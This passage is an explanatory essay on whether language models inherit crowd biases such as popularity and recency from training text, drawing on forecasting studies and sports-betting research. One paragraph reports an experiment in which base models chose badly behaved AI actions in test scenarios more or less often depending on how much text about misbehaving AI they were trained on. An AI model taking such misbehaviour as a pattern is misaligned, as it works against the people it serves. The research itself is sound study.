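# Do language models inherit crowd biases from the text they learn on?

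## What a crowd bias is and how a model could pick one up

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a huge amount of writing, much of it by ordinary members of the public. People now ask such models to answer questions, compare options and estimate the probability of future events. A *crowd bias* is an error that many people make in the same direction, such as the tendency to overrate famous names, recent events and good stories. Averaging people's opinions can cancel out errors when some guesses are too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove an error that nearly everyone shares. Researchers have been trying to find out whether language models repeat these errors and, if they do, whether the errors come from the text.

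As the 2026 football World Cup began, Bet St George, a betting brand built around English national pride, asked 1,000 bettors about England's chances. Four in ten strongly believed England would win, according to SBC News' *Betting firms lay out punters’ faith during World Cup* (2026). That 40% is a share of people, not a probability, so it can't be compared directly with a bookmaker's odds. The bookmaker Betsson offered England at 8.00, so a winning £1 bet returned £8. Such a bet breaks even if England wins one time in eight, or 12.5%, and the bookmaker's margin means that its real estimate was a little lower. Spain, the favourite at 5.60, won the tournament and England came third, according to the betting site Topend Sports. The result alone proves little, since 12.5% chances sometimes come in. But if the odds were roughly right, strong belief in an England win was already a mistake when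 the tournament began.

Now suppose someone asks a language model that learned from those fans' writing for the same probability. Its training text would include many posts predicting an England win, and probably far more pages about England than about Norway. The web also contains bookmakers' odds and the work of professional football forecasters. The model's estimate could therefore be close to the fans' estimate, close to the betting price, or somewhere else, depending on how its developers trained it and what it can read before it answers.

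Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model receives stretches of text from a very large corpus and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more likely. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Post-training* uses example conversations, ratings or rewards to turn it into an assistant. As an example of the proportions, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built fairly small models on 550 billion pieces of text and post-trained them on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

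A forecast is *closed-book* if the model answers without search or supplied documents, and *open-book* if it has access to either. A closed-book forecast of the World Cup draws only on what the model learned in training, while an open-book forecast might also draw on this morning's odds or headlines.

### Popularity, recency and narrative

*Popularity bias* means rating something as more likely, better or truer because it is well known. People who name Sydney as the capital of Australia are probably making this error, as are bettors who back Brazil mainly because everyone has heard of it. For multiple-choice questions, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) defines the bias as a tendency to select popular options over less popular correct ones. One of its measures subtracts the popularity of the correct option from that of the option the model picked, using a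 scale from 0 to 1 that the researchers derived from Wikipedia. A positive average means that the model's picks are more popular, on average, than the correct options.

Fame is often a good clue, which makes the bias harder to define than it sounds. Mount Everest is famous because it is the tallest mountain, as *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) points out, so guessing that the more famous of two peaks is the taller will often work. Famous football clubs also tend to be good. The bias is only the weight a forecaster gives to fame beyond what its predictive value justifies.

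*Recency bias*, which has the same structure, means giving the latest events more weight than their predictive value warrants. Say a team wins half its matches over two seasons and then wins three in a row. The streak is some evidence about the next match, and might justify raising the team's chance of winning it from 50% to 55%. A forecaster who raises it to 80% has given the three recent wins too much weight relative to the previous two seasons.

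*Narrative bias* means rating an outcome as more likely because it fits a vivid or dominant story. Lionel Messi was an obvious candidate for it at the 2026 World Cup, where he had a chance at the all-time scoring record. Someone who raised his odds of finishing as top scorer because it would make a fitting ending would be showing the bias. Bettors as a group apparently didn't, since Messi was third in Betsson's odds for top scorer but only the tenth most backed player. A good story in the newspapers is a reason to look for a bias, but data is needed to confirm it.

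### Measuring an error and its direction

The *signed error* of a forecast is the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A positive error means the forecast was too high. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. Squaring removes the direction of the error and gives big misses much more weight. Lower scores are better. Here are five invented forecasts.

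| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous club A wins | 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Famous club B wins | 0.70 | 0 | +0.70 | 0.49 |
| Famous club C wins | 0.60 | 0 | +0.60 | 0.36 |
| Little-known club D wins | 0.30 | 1 | −0.70 | 0.49 |
| Little-known club E wins | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.40 | +0.12 | 0.284 |

The Brier score is 0.284, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. The average signed error is +0.12, so the forecasts tend to be slightly too high. The error averages about +0.37 on the famous clubs and −0.25 on the little-known ones. Popularity bias would produce this pattern, but five matches are too few to establish it.

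*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. We can check it by grouping the forecasts by stated probability. The three forecasts of 0.60 or more average 0.70, but only one of those three events happened. The two lower forecasts average 0.25, and one of those two events happened. So this forecaster is badly calibrated as well.

Good calibration would not have ruled out a crowd bias, though. Suppose all five forecasts had been 0.60, and two famous clubs had lost while three little-known clubs had won. Three events in five happened, so calibration is perfect and the average signed error is zero. Yet the forecasts were 0.60 too high for each famous club and 0.40 too low for each little-known one. Finding a crowd bias requires splitting the questions by whatever might be misleading people and checking the direction of the error in each group.

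Brier scores for football often add up the squared errors for home win, draw and away win. On that scale, a forecaster who gives each outcome one third scores 0.667. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) uses this scale and reports scores of 0.506 to 0.546 for seven models on 104 matches, so its scores should be compared with 0.667 rather than 0.25.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) applied all three measures to real forecasts. He asked three models, all since superseded, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The models were given some background on each question but could not search. All three leaned towards "yes", with average signed errors between +0.07 and +0.14. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for Metaculus's human community. They were also poorly calibrated in the middle of the range, where events given about a 50% chance happened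 less than half the time. The models may have seen some of the answers in training. When the 27% of questions that looked suspicious were excluded, their scores worsened to between 0.212 and 0.248, hardly better than answering 50% every time. A lean towards "yes" is a systematic error, but it is a crowd bias only if people lean that way too.

### Four routes into a forecast

One way a model could come to overrate England is through *exposure*, meaning how often a name or claim occurs in the pretraining corpus. Even if match reports, transfer gossip and shirt adverts never predict an England win, they make "England" a likely next word in sentences about football, and this may lead the model to favour England in its forecasts. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that two models' popularity judgments closely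 track how often names occur in the pretraining data.

A model could also pick up a crowd bias from opinions stated in the corpus. In this case the text itself contains the error ("England will win it this year"), and pretraining rewards the model for predicting sentences like that one. Surrounding warnings may not help much. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments in which models absorbed claims from training documents even when a notice at the top said the document was false, although the same models could easily spot the notice when asked about it.

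Crowd biases might survive pretraining because a shared error gives the model a regularity to learn, while scattered errors can partly cancel out. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) offers some evidence for this from small models trained on mathematics problems. Every problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that merely copied frequencies would split its probability evenly between them. When the mistakes were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters, tiny by current standards) gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, while the smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the mistakes all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got no advantage at any size, with shares between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the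 shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The correct solution did have some advantage over another consistent rule, which made only the first multiplication wrong. Arithmetic is also very different from opinions about football, so the evidence for crowd biases is indirect.

Post-training is a separate source of bias. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer confident ones about familiar names, their ratings will push the model toward such answers, whatever the corpus contained. The last source is the documents a model reads while making an open-book forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model with search can find the current market probability and copy it. The model would then reproduce the crowd's error along with its knowledge, without having learned either.

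Only exposure and stated opinions count as inheritance from the text a model learned on, because they act through the pretraining corpus. A bias from post-training may well be human too, since raters are members of the public, but it comes from examples and ratings that a developer chose, and the same base model might not have it after different post-training. A bias inherited from documents should disappear if the model is trained without them.

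Separating the effects of pretraining from those of post-training is harder. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, combined each of two pretrained models with each of two sets of post-training data. They tested the four resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is worded. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same post-training data. On a measure of how clearly the models separated into groups, where 0 is no separation and 1 is perfect separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by post-training data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, and post-training shifted some biases considerably. The two pretrained models differed in design as well as in training text, so the experiment points to pretraining but doesn't show that the text was responsible.

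### What would prove inheritance

A convincing case for inheritance needs three things:

1. The public errs on some set of questions, in a direction one can measure.
2. The model errs in the same direction on the same questions.
3. Changing the training text changes the model's error.

The first two aren't enough, because people and models can make the same error without being biased. Norway knocked Brazil out of the 2026 World Cup, although Betsson had priced Brazil at 9.00 to win the tournament and Norway at 31.00. Fans, bookmakers and models that favoured Brazil in that match all erred in the same direction, and so would an unbiased forecaster with the same information. Averaging over many questions partly addresses this problem, but it can't show where the model's error came from.

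*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) made the early case that language models imitate common misconceptions. It introduced 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief, and coined the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, against 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. To test whether the questions' odd phrasing had confused the models, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. On these controls, larger models did better than smaller ones.

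TruthfulQA is now outdated. More capable models later scored higher on it, and *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Even the original result falls short of the three-part test. Lin and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently got right while writing over half of the set, so the 58% figure is weak evidence about questions in general. The human score came from one participant with internet access, so it doesn't show how many people hold each misconception. Nobody tested whether altering the training text would change the models' answers.

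*When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) later filled some of these gaps by testing people and models on the same statements about autism. It found error rates of 36.2% for people and 44.8% for models. These results roughly meet the first two conditions, but the models did not simply reproduce people's errors. They did better than people on myths that scientists have widely debunked, such as the idea that screen use causes autism, perhaps because the training text also includes the debunkings.

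Spiro concludes that models inherited human biases in forecasting, because the models' errors by topic correlated at 0.87 with those people made before ChatGPT appeared. That correlation is based on only five topics. On technology questions, people and models were both too high by 0.25, but on economics and health, people's average error was close to zero and the models' was not. Spiro also did not vary the training text, so inheritance is one of several possible explanations.

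Two experiments varied how often a claim appeared in the training text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on true and false statements about 52 items (one false statement was that Marseille is the capital of France). When falsehoods made up 10% of the new text, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when falsehoods made up half the text, and to more than 55% when they made up at least 90%. So repetition can overwrite a fact, though here it took a high share of falsehoods in text about very few items.

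Tice and colleagues came closer to the ideal by pretraining models from scratch on varied text. They studied AI behavior by asking each model to choose between a well-behaved and a badly behaved action in invented scenarios. A base model trained on ordinary web text chose the badly behaved action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding stories of badly behaved AI to the ordinary text raised it to 51%, and adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Post-training shrank the differences between models but didn't eliminate them. It also changed their ranking, so that the model trained on the extra stories of badly behaved AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The equivalent experiment for forecasting would pretrain one model with the football fans' posts and another without them, then compare their signed errors on the same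 fixtures.

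## How betting markets reveal the biases of the public

To show that a model inherited the public's error, researchers first need to know what that error is. Betting provides an unusually good record of it because each bet has a price, an event that settles it (usually within days) and sometimes a count of how much money went on each side. The result of a game doesn't depend on what bettors hoped for, so researchers can compare prices and money with what happened over thousands of games. Economists have often used this record to look for *sentiment bias*, which means betting for reasons of attachment or popularity that are unrelated to the chance of winning.

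Brian Soebbing, who teaches sports finance in Edmonton, asks each new class how many would always bet on the Oilers, the local ice hockey team. Most students raise a hand, according to the University of Alberta's *How bookmakers tip sports betting odds in their favour* (2019). A few say they would bet against the Oilers to get either an Oilers win or some money, so a bet doesn't always reflect what the bettor believes will happen.

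### Odds, spreads and the bookmaker's margin

European bookmakers quote decimal odds, like the 8.00 on England. *Sentiment in the betting market on Spanish football* (Forrest and Simmons, 2008) gives the example of Sevilla at 2.20 to win a match, a bet that breaks even if Sevilla wins 45.5% of the time (1/2.20). Suppose the draw is at 3.20 and the opponent at 3.00. Those bets break even at 31.3% and 33.3%, and the three percentages add up to 110%. The extra 10% is the source of the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each percentage by 1.10 makes them add up to 100% and gives Sevilla an *implied probability* of about 41%. This method assumes the bookmaker spreads the margin evenly over the three outcomes, which may not be true.

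American bookmakers often use a *point spread*, a handicap that turns an uneven game into a roughly even bet. When the Chicago Bulls played the Philadelphia 76ers in April 1996, the spread was 20 points. A bet on Chicago paid out only if Chicago won by more than 20, and a bet on Philadelphia paid out if Philadelphia won, or lost by less than 20. Chicago won 112–82, which "covered the spread". If the margin had been exactly 20, bookmakers would have refunded the stakes.

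At the standard price, a bettor risks $110 to win $100 on either side, and must win 52.4% of these bets to break even. If two bettors take opposite sides, the bookmaker collects $220, returns $210 to the winner and keeps $10, or 4.5% of the money staked. The share a bookmaker keeps when the money on the two sides balances is called the *hold*.

Spreads are useful for studying bias because each side should cover about half the time. If popular teams cover only 48% of the time over many seasons, their spreads have been set too high. Bettors don't seem to account for even the bookmaker's usual margin. Stanford University's *The rise of sports betting* describes a study in which bettors expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar. They especially underestimated their losses on parlays, which combine several bets into one.

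### Are popular teams a bad bet?

Avery and Chevalier (1999) were among the first to test this in the National Football League (NFL), the top league in American football. They used expert opinions, the previous year's results and conference membership to identify the teams likely to attract sentimental bets. As they expected, bets on these "glamorous" teams lost more than other bets, and Las Vegas bookmakers offered less generous spreads on them.

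Forrest and Simmons found the opposite in Spain. They used one bookmaker's odds on 1,510 top-division matches from 2001 to 2005, giving 3,020 possible bets on a team to win. They measured popularity by the difference between the two clubs' average home attendance in the previous season. They then estimated each team's chance of winning from the probability implied by the odds, whether the team was at home, and the attendance gap. Every extra 10,000 spectators in the gap, which reached about 64,000, went with a chance of winning about 2 percentage points higher than the other two factors predicted. In 907 Scottish matches, the corresponding figure was about 5 points. The attendance gap would have added nothing to the estimates if the odds had fully reflected club size. Bets on big clubs were therefore better value than they should have been, other things being equal.

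The advantage persisted into the following season. Betting on every Spanish club whose average crowd exceeded its opponent's by more than 20,000 lost 2.3% of the money staked, while random betting lost about 16%. There were only 70 such bets, so luck could account for much of the gap, but Forrest and Simmons report similar small losses in each of the four earlier seasons, which makes the pattern more believable.

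Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2011) also found better odds on popular clubs in English football, with a larger difference at weekends, when more casual fans bet. In *Sentiment Bias in National Basketball Association Betting*, Feddersen, Humphreys and Soebbing (2018) compare that result with their own, from 32,664 NBA games between 1981 and 2012. They measured a team's popularity by how full its arena had been in the previous season and by its share of fans' votes for the annual all-star game. On both measures, popular home teams had more demanding spreads than their winning records and the other controls predicted.

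The article puts the arena effect at 1.3 points of spread for every one per cent difference in how full the arenas were. The average difference was about 16.5%, so this would add more than 20 points to a typical spread, as many as separated the Bulls from the much weaker 76ers. But Soebbing told the University of Alberta that popularity adds only a fraction of a point. The 1.3 points probably refer to the difference between an empty arena and a full one, which would make the average effect about 0.2 points.

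It isn't clear that this was overcharging. If bookmakers had made popular home teams give away too many points, those teams should have covered the spread less than half the time. In the 1,235 games where the home team's advantage in arena attendance was largest, bets on it won 51.85% of the time, which isn't enough for a profit. Feddersen and colleagues think bookmakers shade the spread to profit from fans, but popular teams may have been a little better than their records suggested, and the spread may have correctly allowed for it. In either case, an excess of a fifth of a point in the spread would be hard to detect.

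Later results are just as mixed. Feddersen, Soebbing and Humphreys (2013), in *Sentiment Bias and Asset Prices*, used Facebook "likes" to measure popularity in seven European and North American leagues. Popular teams had more favourable betting lines, but bets on them were no more likely to win. The same three economists also compared the NBA and the NFL over the 2012–13 to 2016–17 seasons and found signs of sentimental betting in the NFL, particularly at weekends, but none in the NBA.

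### How bookmakers price for fans

According to the traditional account, a bookmaker adjusts the price until equal amounts of money are bet on each side, then keeps a commission whichever side wins. If so, the price would directly measure the betting public's opinion, and an overrated team would always be a bad bet.

Levitt's 2002 working paper *How Do Markets Function?*, which became an influential 2004 article, tested this using all 19,770 picks from a contest at an online bookmaker. In the 2001–02 NFL season, 285 people paid $250 each to enter and picked five games a week against the spread. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on one side, and 60.6% of all picks were for the favourite. Visiting favourites attracted 68.2% of the picks in their games, but those picks won only 47.8% of the time.

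One season is too short to establish a win rate, since the result over 236 games will often differ from a true rate of 50% by two or three percentage points by chance. So Levitt checked almost 5,000 games from 1980 to 2001. Visiting favourites had covered the spread in 46.7% of their games, and betting against all of them would have made a small profit over the two decades.

Levitt argues that bookmakers forecast games better than most bettors and also know which side bettors like. A bookmaker who knows that the public likes favourites can set the favourite's spread slightly too high. Most fans of the favourite bet on it anyway, and they lose more than half the time. Levitt estimated that this reduced bettors' overall success rate from 50% to 49.45%, which would raise the bookmaker's gross profit by 23%. The bookmaker can't raise the spread much further, because unsentimental bettors would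 start to make money on the underdog.

Unlike ordinary wagers, every contest pick counted the same, and most of the prize money went to the winner, which gave entrants a reason to pick unpopular teams. That incentive would tend to hide a preference for favourites, so it probably doesn't explain the 60.6%. The 23% is less reliable because it uses win rates from a single season. Humphreys, Paul and Weinbach, in *Bettor Biases and the ‘Home-Underdog’ Bias in the NFL*, also found that bettors predictably back the best teams, and that bookmakers don't appear to balance the money bet on each side.

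This explains why a glamorous team might be a bad bet, but it makes the Spanish result harder to understand. Forrest and Simmons point out that Levitt's model assumes bettors who dislike the price of one team will switch to the other. A Manchester United supporter who thinks the odds are too low is unlikely to bet on Liverpool, just as he wouldn't buy a Liverpool shirt because United's had become too expensive. He will bet less or find another bookmaker. If enough fans behave like this, a bookmaker can make more money by offering them better odds.

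Whether fans can shop around would then matter. All but one of the Las Vegas bookmakers used the same odds-setting firm, so bettors there had little choice. Illegal bookmakers in New York, whose customers needed to trust them, charged more for bets on local teams. European football fans could compare several reputable bookmakers online. In Franck and colleagues' model, the price can likewise move in either direction, depending on the kind of sentiment and how strongly fans respond to price.

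The competition explanation fits the broad pattern, but these markets also differ in sport, type of bet and period, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of competition. Forrest and Simmons consider whether their own result could instead arise because odds-setters underestimate how often a big club recovers from bad form. They doubt it, because bookmakers' football odds had proved at least as accurate as the best statistical model then available.

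Competition may also remove the distortion. Flepp, Nüesch and Franck (2016), in *Does Bettor Sentiment Affect Bookmaker Pricing?*, studied bets on whether a football match would have more than 2.5 goals. On average, more than 80% of the money bet on a match was on "over", since it is more fun to cheer for goals than against them. Yet they found no systematic bias in the returns, and suggest that easy price comparison prevented bookmakers from exploiting the imbalance. Competition may be less effective at removing distortions caused by national loyalty. Braun and Kvasnicka (2013), in *National Sentiment and Economic Behavior*, found that European online bookmakers systematically mispriced bets on their own countries' football teams, in ways that bettors' loyalty or overconfidence could explain.

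### Favourites and longshots

At racetracks, bets on horses with little chance of winning lose much more, on average, than bets on favourites. Economists call this the *favourite-longshot bias*, and it is the oldest known pattern in betting prices. Suppose horses at odds of 51.00, where a winning £1 bet returns £51, win one race in a hundred. A person who bets £1 on each of a hundred such horses loses £49 on average, while the same amount spread over favourites might lose £10.

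Many racetracks pool all the stakes, take a cut, and share the rest among the winners. Under this *pari-mutuel* system the public's bets set the odds, so bad returns on longshots mean that the public has bet too much on them. Bettors may overestimate small chances, or they may enjoy the prospect of a big win. Bookmakers set their own odds, and one who fears customers with inside information may cut the odds on outsiders, since a single well-informed bet at long odds is expensive. Longshots could then give bad returns even if the public had made no error.

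Evidence for the bias also comes from football betting. Whelan studied bets on Betfair, an exchange where some bettors post offers and others accept them. Whelan's model predicts that those who accept offers will lose more as their chance of winning falls, and bets made before matches and early in play fitted it closely. Later in matches, even bettors who had posted the offers lost heavily on longshots, and accepting offers on favourites became profitable.

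In some team sports the bias seems to be reversed. Researchers have reported worse returns on favourites in baseball and ice hockey, and Forrest and Simmons found the same tendency in Spain. After they accounted for home advantage and club size, a 10-point rise in implied probability went with only a 6.5-point rise in the chance of winning. In Scotland the rise was 8.3 points, too close to 10 to rule out accurate pricing.

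Part of the disagreement may come from popularity. Favourites tend to be big clubs with many fans. If bookmakers overcharge those fans, favourites will look like bad bets even if nobody has misjudged long or short odds. Forrest and Simmons warn that researchers who ignore popularity can mistake one bias for the other. Levitt also cautions against confusing his result with the racetrack bias. A point spread gives both teams about an even chance of winning the bet, so it involves no longshots. The bettors he studied preferred strong teams, whereas racetrack bettors seem to prefer longshots.

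The favourite-longshot bias can also make implied probabilities less reliable. If a bookmaker builds more of its margin into the odds on outsiders, removing the margin by dividing every implied probability by the same number leaves the outsiders' probabilities too high and the favourites' too low. A language model that gave outsiders a lower chance than the odds did could therefore be more accurate than the market.

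### Lean, shading and profit

Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, distinguishes the public's *lean* from the bookmaker's *shading*, which discussions of betting often conflate. The lean is the excess of the public's money on one side over what the price implies. The shading is the gap between the price and the true probability. Levitt's argument depends on both, because a bookmaker profits from the public's preference for favourites only by making favourites too expensive.

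For a spread bet with the same payout on both sides and no refunds, Dmochowski derives this formula:

expected margin = hold + 2(1 + φ) × (shading × lean + outcome covariance)

Here φ is the profit on a winning $1 bet, and the hold is (1 − φ)/2. At the standard price, φ is 100/110, or 0.909, and the hold is about 4.5%. The *outcome covariance* is positive if the public's money on a side tends to be higher in the games that side loses, and negative if it tends to be higher in the games that side wins. Levitt's model in effect sets it to zero.

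Suppose a popular home team attracts 70% of the money, and the bookmaker sets a spread that the team covers only 48% of the time. The price implies 50%, so the lean is 0.20 (70% minus 50%) and the shading is 0.02 (50% minus 48%). Multiplying their product, 0.004, by 2 × 1.909 gives 0.015, or 1.5%. If the outcome covariance is zero, the expected margin is 4.5% plus this 1.5%, which comes to about 6.1% using unrounded figures.

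We can check this with $100 of bets, $70 on the home team and $30 on the visitors. When the home team covers, the bookmaker keeps the $30 staked on the visitors and pays $63.63 in winnings, a loss of $33.63. When it doesn't, the bookmaker keeps the $70 and pays $27.27, a gain of $42.73. The home team covers 48% of the time, so the bookmaker gains $6.08 on average.

Changing the two inputs gives the following margins, again with no outcome covariance.

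| Money on the home team | How often it covers | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 70% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 48% | 4.5% |
| 70% | 48% | 6.1% |
| 70% | 52% | 3.0% |

In the second row, the public strongly favours the home team, but the bookmaker earns nothing extra because the price is accurate. So a normal profit margin doesn't show that the public is unbiased. The last row resembles what Forrest and Simmons found in Spain, where bookmakers seemed to offer fans a discount. The bookmaker in this row gives up a third of the margin and needs about 50% more in bets to earn the same profit.

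The covariance term can have a large effect on the margin. If the price is exactly right but the home team's share of the money averages 5 percentage points higher in games it fails to cover than in games it covers, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.0125. This adds 4.8 percentage points to the margin, more than doubling it.

### What 1,139 baseball games showed

Dmochowski tested these ideas on Major League Baseball games from the summer of 2026, using hourly figures that the bookmaker DraftKings publishes on where its customers' money goes. The bets were on the *run line*, a fixed handicap of 1.5 runs, with payouts that depend on the teams' strength.

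The public leaned very strongly towards favourites. Favourites' share of the money exceeded their implied probability by 29.6 percentage points when the home team was the favourite and by 24.5 points when the visitors were. So even slight shading of the odds would have been lucrative, with each percentage point adding 1.35% of all money staked to the bookmaker's margin.

Dmochowski found no matching shading. The bookmaker's average margin was 5.2% (uncertainty range 0.9% to 9.4%), against a hold of 4.4%. On average, prices matched results to within half a percentage point, with an uncertainty of about 3 points in either direction. The profit data are consistent with shading of up to 3.7 percentage points towards the public's side.

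Baseball bookmakers could have shaded their prices as Levitt described and stayed under that limit of 3.7 percentage points, where this test might not detect it. In Levitt's long NFL record, favourites covered the spread about 48% of the time and visiting favourites 46.7%, which corresponds to shading of about 2 and 3.3 points. Dmochowski treats the result as a failure to detect shading, not as proof that the prices were accurate. Errors unrelated to the public's lean are even harder to find. In simulations, the profit test caught a 5-point error 88% of the time when it matched the lean and 6% of the time when it didn't. The data also come from one bookmaker and one kind of bet, and they give shares of the money for each game but not the dollar totals.

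The public's apparent tendency to back losing teams came almost entirely from combining two kinds of game. The home team's share of the money averaged 56.4% in games where it lost the bet and 50.6% where it won, but this difference nearly vanished when Dmochowski separated games with a home favourite from games with a visiting favourite. Home favourites attracted more money and also lost the bet slightly more often, which created a link in the combined data that was nearly absent within each kind of game. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A comparison of a model's errors on famous and obscure teams could be misleading in the same way if it ignored which teams were favourites.

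Dmochowski also used the hourly data to test whether customers' money moved the price, and found that it didn't, at least in this market. When the price of the home team rose by one percentage point, the team's share of the money fell by about 0.2 points over the next few hours. But when its share of the money rose, the price didn't change in response.

### Public opinion and the price are two crowds

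Public opinion and the betting price can be wrong in different ways if the public's money doesn't set the price. Public opinion is what people believe and say about a game, and their bets give some evidence of it. Professional odds-setters choose the price, and they also have to consider well-informed customers. In the baseball data, the public heavily favoured one side, while the price had no detectable error. NFL prices were skewed towards the public's preferences, but only by two or three points. In Spain, the price gave popular clubs too little chance, so the direction of a pricing error doesn't reliably show which way the public is wrong.

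The lean is also an imperfect measure of what people believe. If every bettor thinks the favourite has a 53% chance of covering, all the money may go on the favourite, although nobody's estimate is far from 50%. Some of the money comes from people who like having a stake in their team and know the odds are poor. Levitt notes that a preference for favourites needn't be irrational if betting on them is more enjoyable. A lean of 25 points therefore shows which side the public prefers, but it doesn't mean the public's probabilities are off by 25 points. To measure that error, researchers would have to ask people for probabilities and compare them with results.

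A language model that learned mainly from what fans write should overrate popular teams. One that learned mainly from the odds should make small errors that resemble the market's own. For Spanish football in 2001–05, that would have meant slightly *underrating* Barcelona and Real Madrid. A researcher therefore needs to compare a model's forecasts with the public's estimates, the odds and the results.

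It takes many games to distinguish bias in the odds from luck. Even over 2,500 games, far more than the 104 in a World Cup, an error of two percentage points on even-chance bets is only twice the typical variation due to chance.

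## The view that models mirror the public they learned from

Spiro argues that language models' forecasts repeat errors that people were already making. He writes that the models "overestimate what we collectively overestimate" because they learned from the same news, public debate and written record that shaped human forecasters' expectations.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built their models separately, yet the models tend to get the same questions wrong. This suggests a common cause, and all three companies trained on large parts of the public internet. People also showed a similar pattern of errors before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't have picked it up from chatbots. Spiro worries about the effect on people's judgment, and expects models to entrench existing errors more than they introduce new ones. A colleague might disagree with someone's mistaken hunch and make them think again,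 but a chatbot that learned the same mistake will reinforce it.

He accepts that similar post-training or model design could also explain why the models agree. His evidence comes from Metaculus questions, which he used to compare the models with each other, look for the models' influence on human forecasters, and compare human and model errors by topic.

### What a correlation of 0.77 shows

Spiro correlated the signed errors of each pair of models across all 568 questions. A correlation of 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. Leaving out the questions whose answers the models had probably seen made almost no difference. Spiro cites research from 2014 that puts the correlation between people's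 errors at 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

Forecasters' signed errors can correlate even when none of them has learned a bias, because every error on a question includes the same outcome. If two forecasters answer 50% to every question, both have an error of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors correlate at exactly 1.

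A less extreme example shows that forecasters who make their mistakes independently can have errors that correlate almost as strongly as the published figure for the three models. Say half the events happen, and two forecasters always answer either 75% or 25%. Each is on the right side three times in four, independently of the other. Their Brier score is 0.1875, slightly worse than the models' 0.161 to 0.183. Their errors average −0.375 on the events that happened and +0.375 on the rest, which gives a covariance of 0.375², or 0.141. Dividing by the variance of the errors, 0.1875, gives a correlation of 0.75.

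More generally, if well-calibrated forecasters of equal skill make independent mistakes, the expected correlation between their errors is their Brier score divided by the variance of the outcomes (0.25 when half the events happen). For forecasters as accurate as the Metaculus community, which has a Brier score of 0.084, that correlation would be about 0.34. Less accurate forecasters have more strongly correlated errors even when they share no misconceptions, so some of the contrast between models and people may just be a difference in skill.

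The models probably still share some mistakes, since they were trained on so much of the same text. They were also badly calibrated, so the formula is only a rough guide to them. But 0.77 doesn't measure how much their mistakes overlap. A better test would correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't, which would give zero for the two invented forecasters. A high figure on that test would matter to anyone hoping to improve forecasts by averaging several models, but it wouldn't show whether the mistakes came from the public.

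### Did forecasters copy the models?

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Spiro took 179 questions that were open before and after that date and measured how far the Metaculus community's forecasts moved between the end of October 2022 and the beginning of February 2023. He then checked whether they had moved towards the models' forecasts and found a weak correlation of 0.20.

People and models could both have been moving towards the truth, so he estimated the two influences together:

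change in forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (model's forecast − earlier forecast)

Suppose the community had put an event at 70%, the models put it at 50%, and it didn't happen. The outcome term lowers the forecast by 4.3 percentage points and the model term lowers it by half a point. Adding the constant brings the predicted fall to about 6 points. The model term could be due to chance (p = 0.36), but a study with 179 questions would detect a real influence of that size only 23% of the time. Spiro estimates that a study would need about 500 questions to detect it.

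The original correlation of 0.20 was doubtful evidence of copying anyway, because the study subtracts the earlier forecast from both quantities. If the community's October forecast happened to be too high, its later forecast and the models' forecasts would probably both be lower. That would produce a positive correlation even if nobody had used a chatbot. So the study gives little reason to think that Metaculus forecasters copied the models, but it can't rule that out.

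### The match between human and model errors

The claim that the models inherited the community's biases depends mostly on the comparison by topic. Spiro averaged the three models' signed errors within each of five topics and did the same for the community's errors, separating questions that resolved before November 2022 from later ones.

| Topic | People's error before (questions) | People's error after (questions) | Models' error |
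|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +0.250 (16) | −0.081 (8) | +0.249 |
| Society | +0.133 (31) | +0.027 (15) | +0.167 |
| Health | −0.016 (34) | +0.168 (6) | +0.121 |
| Economics | +0.001 (20) | +0.017 (11) | +0.079 |
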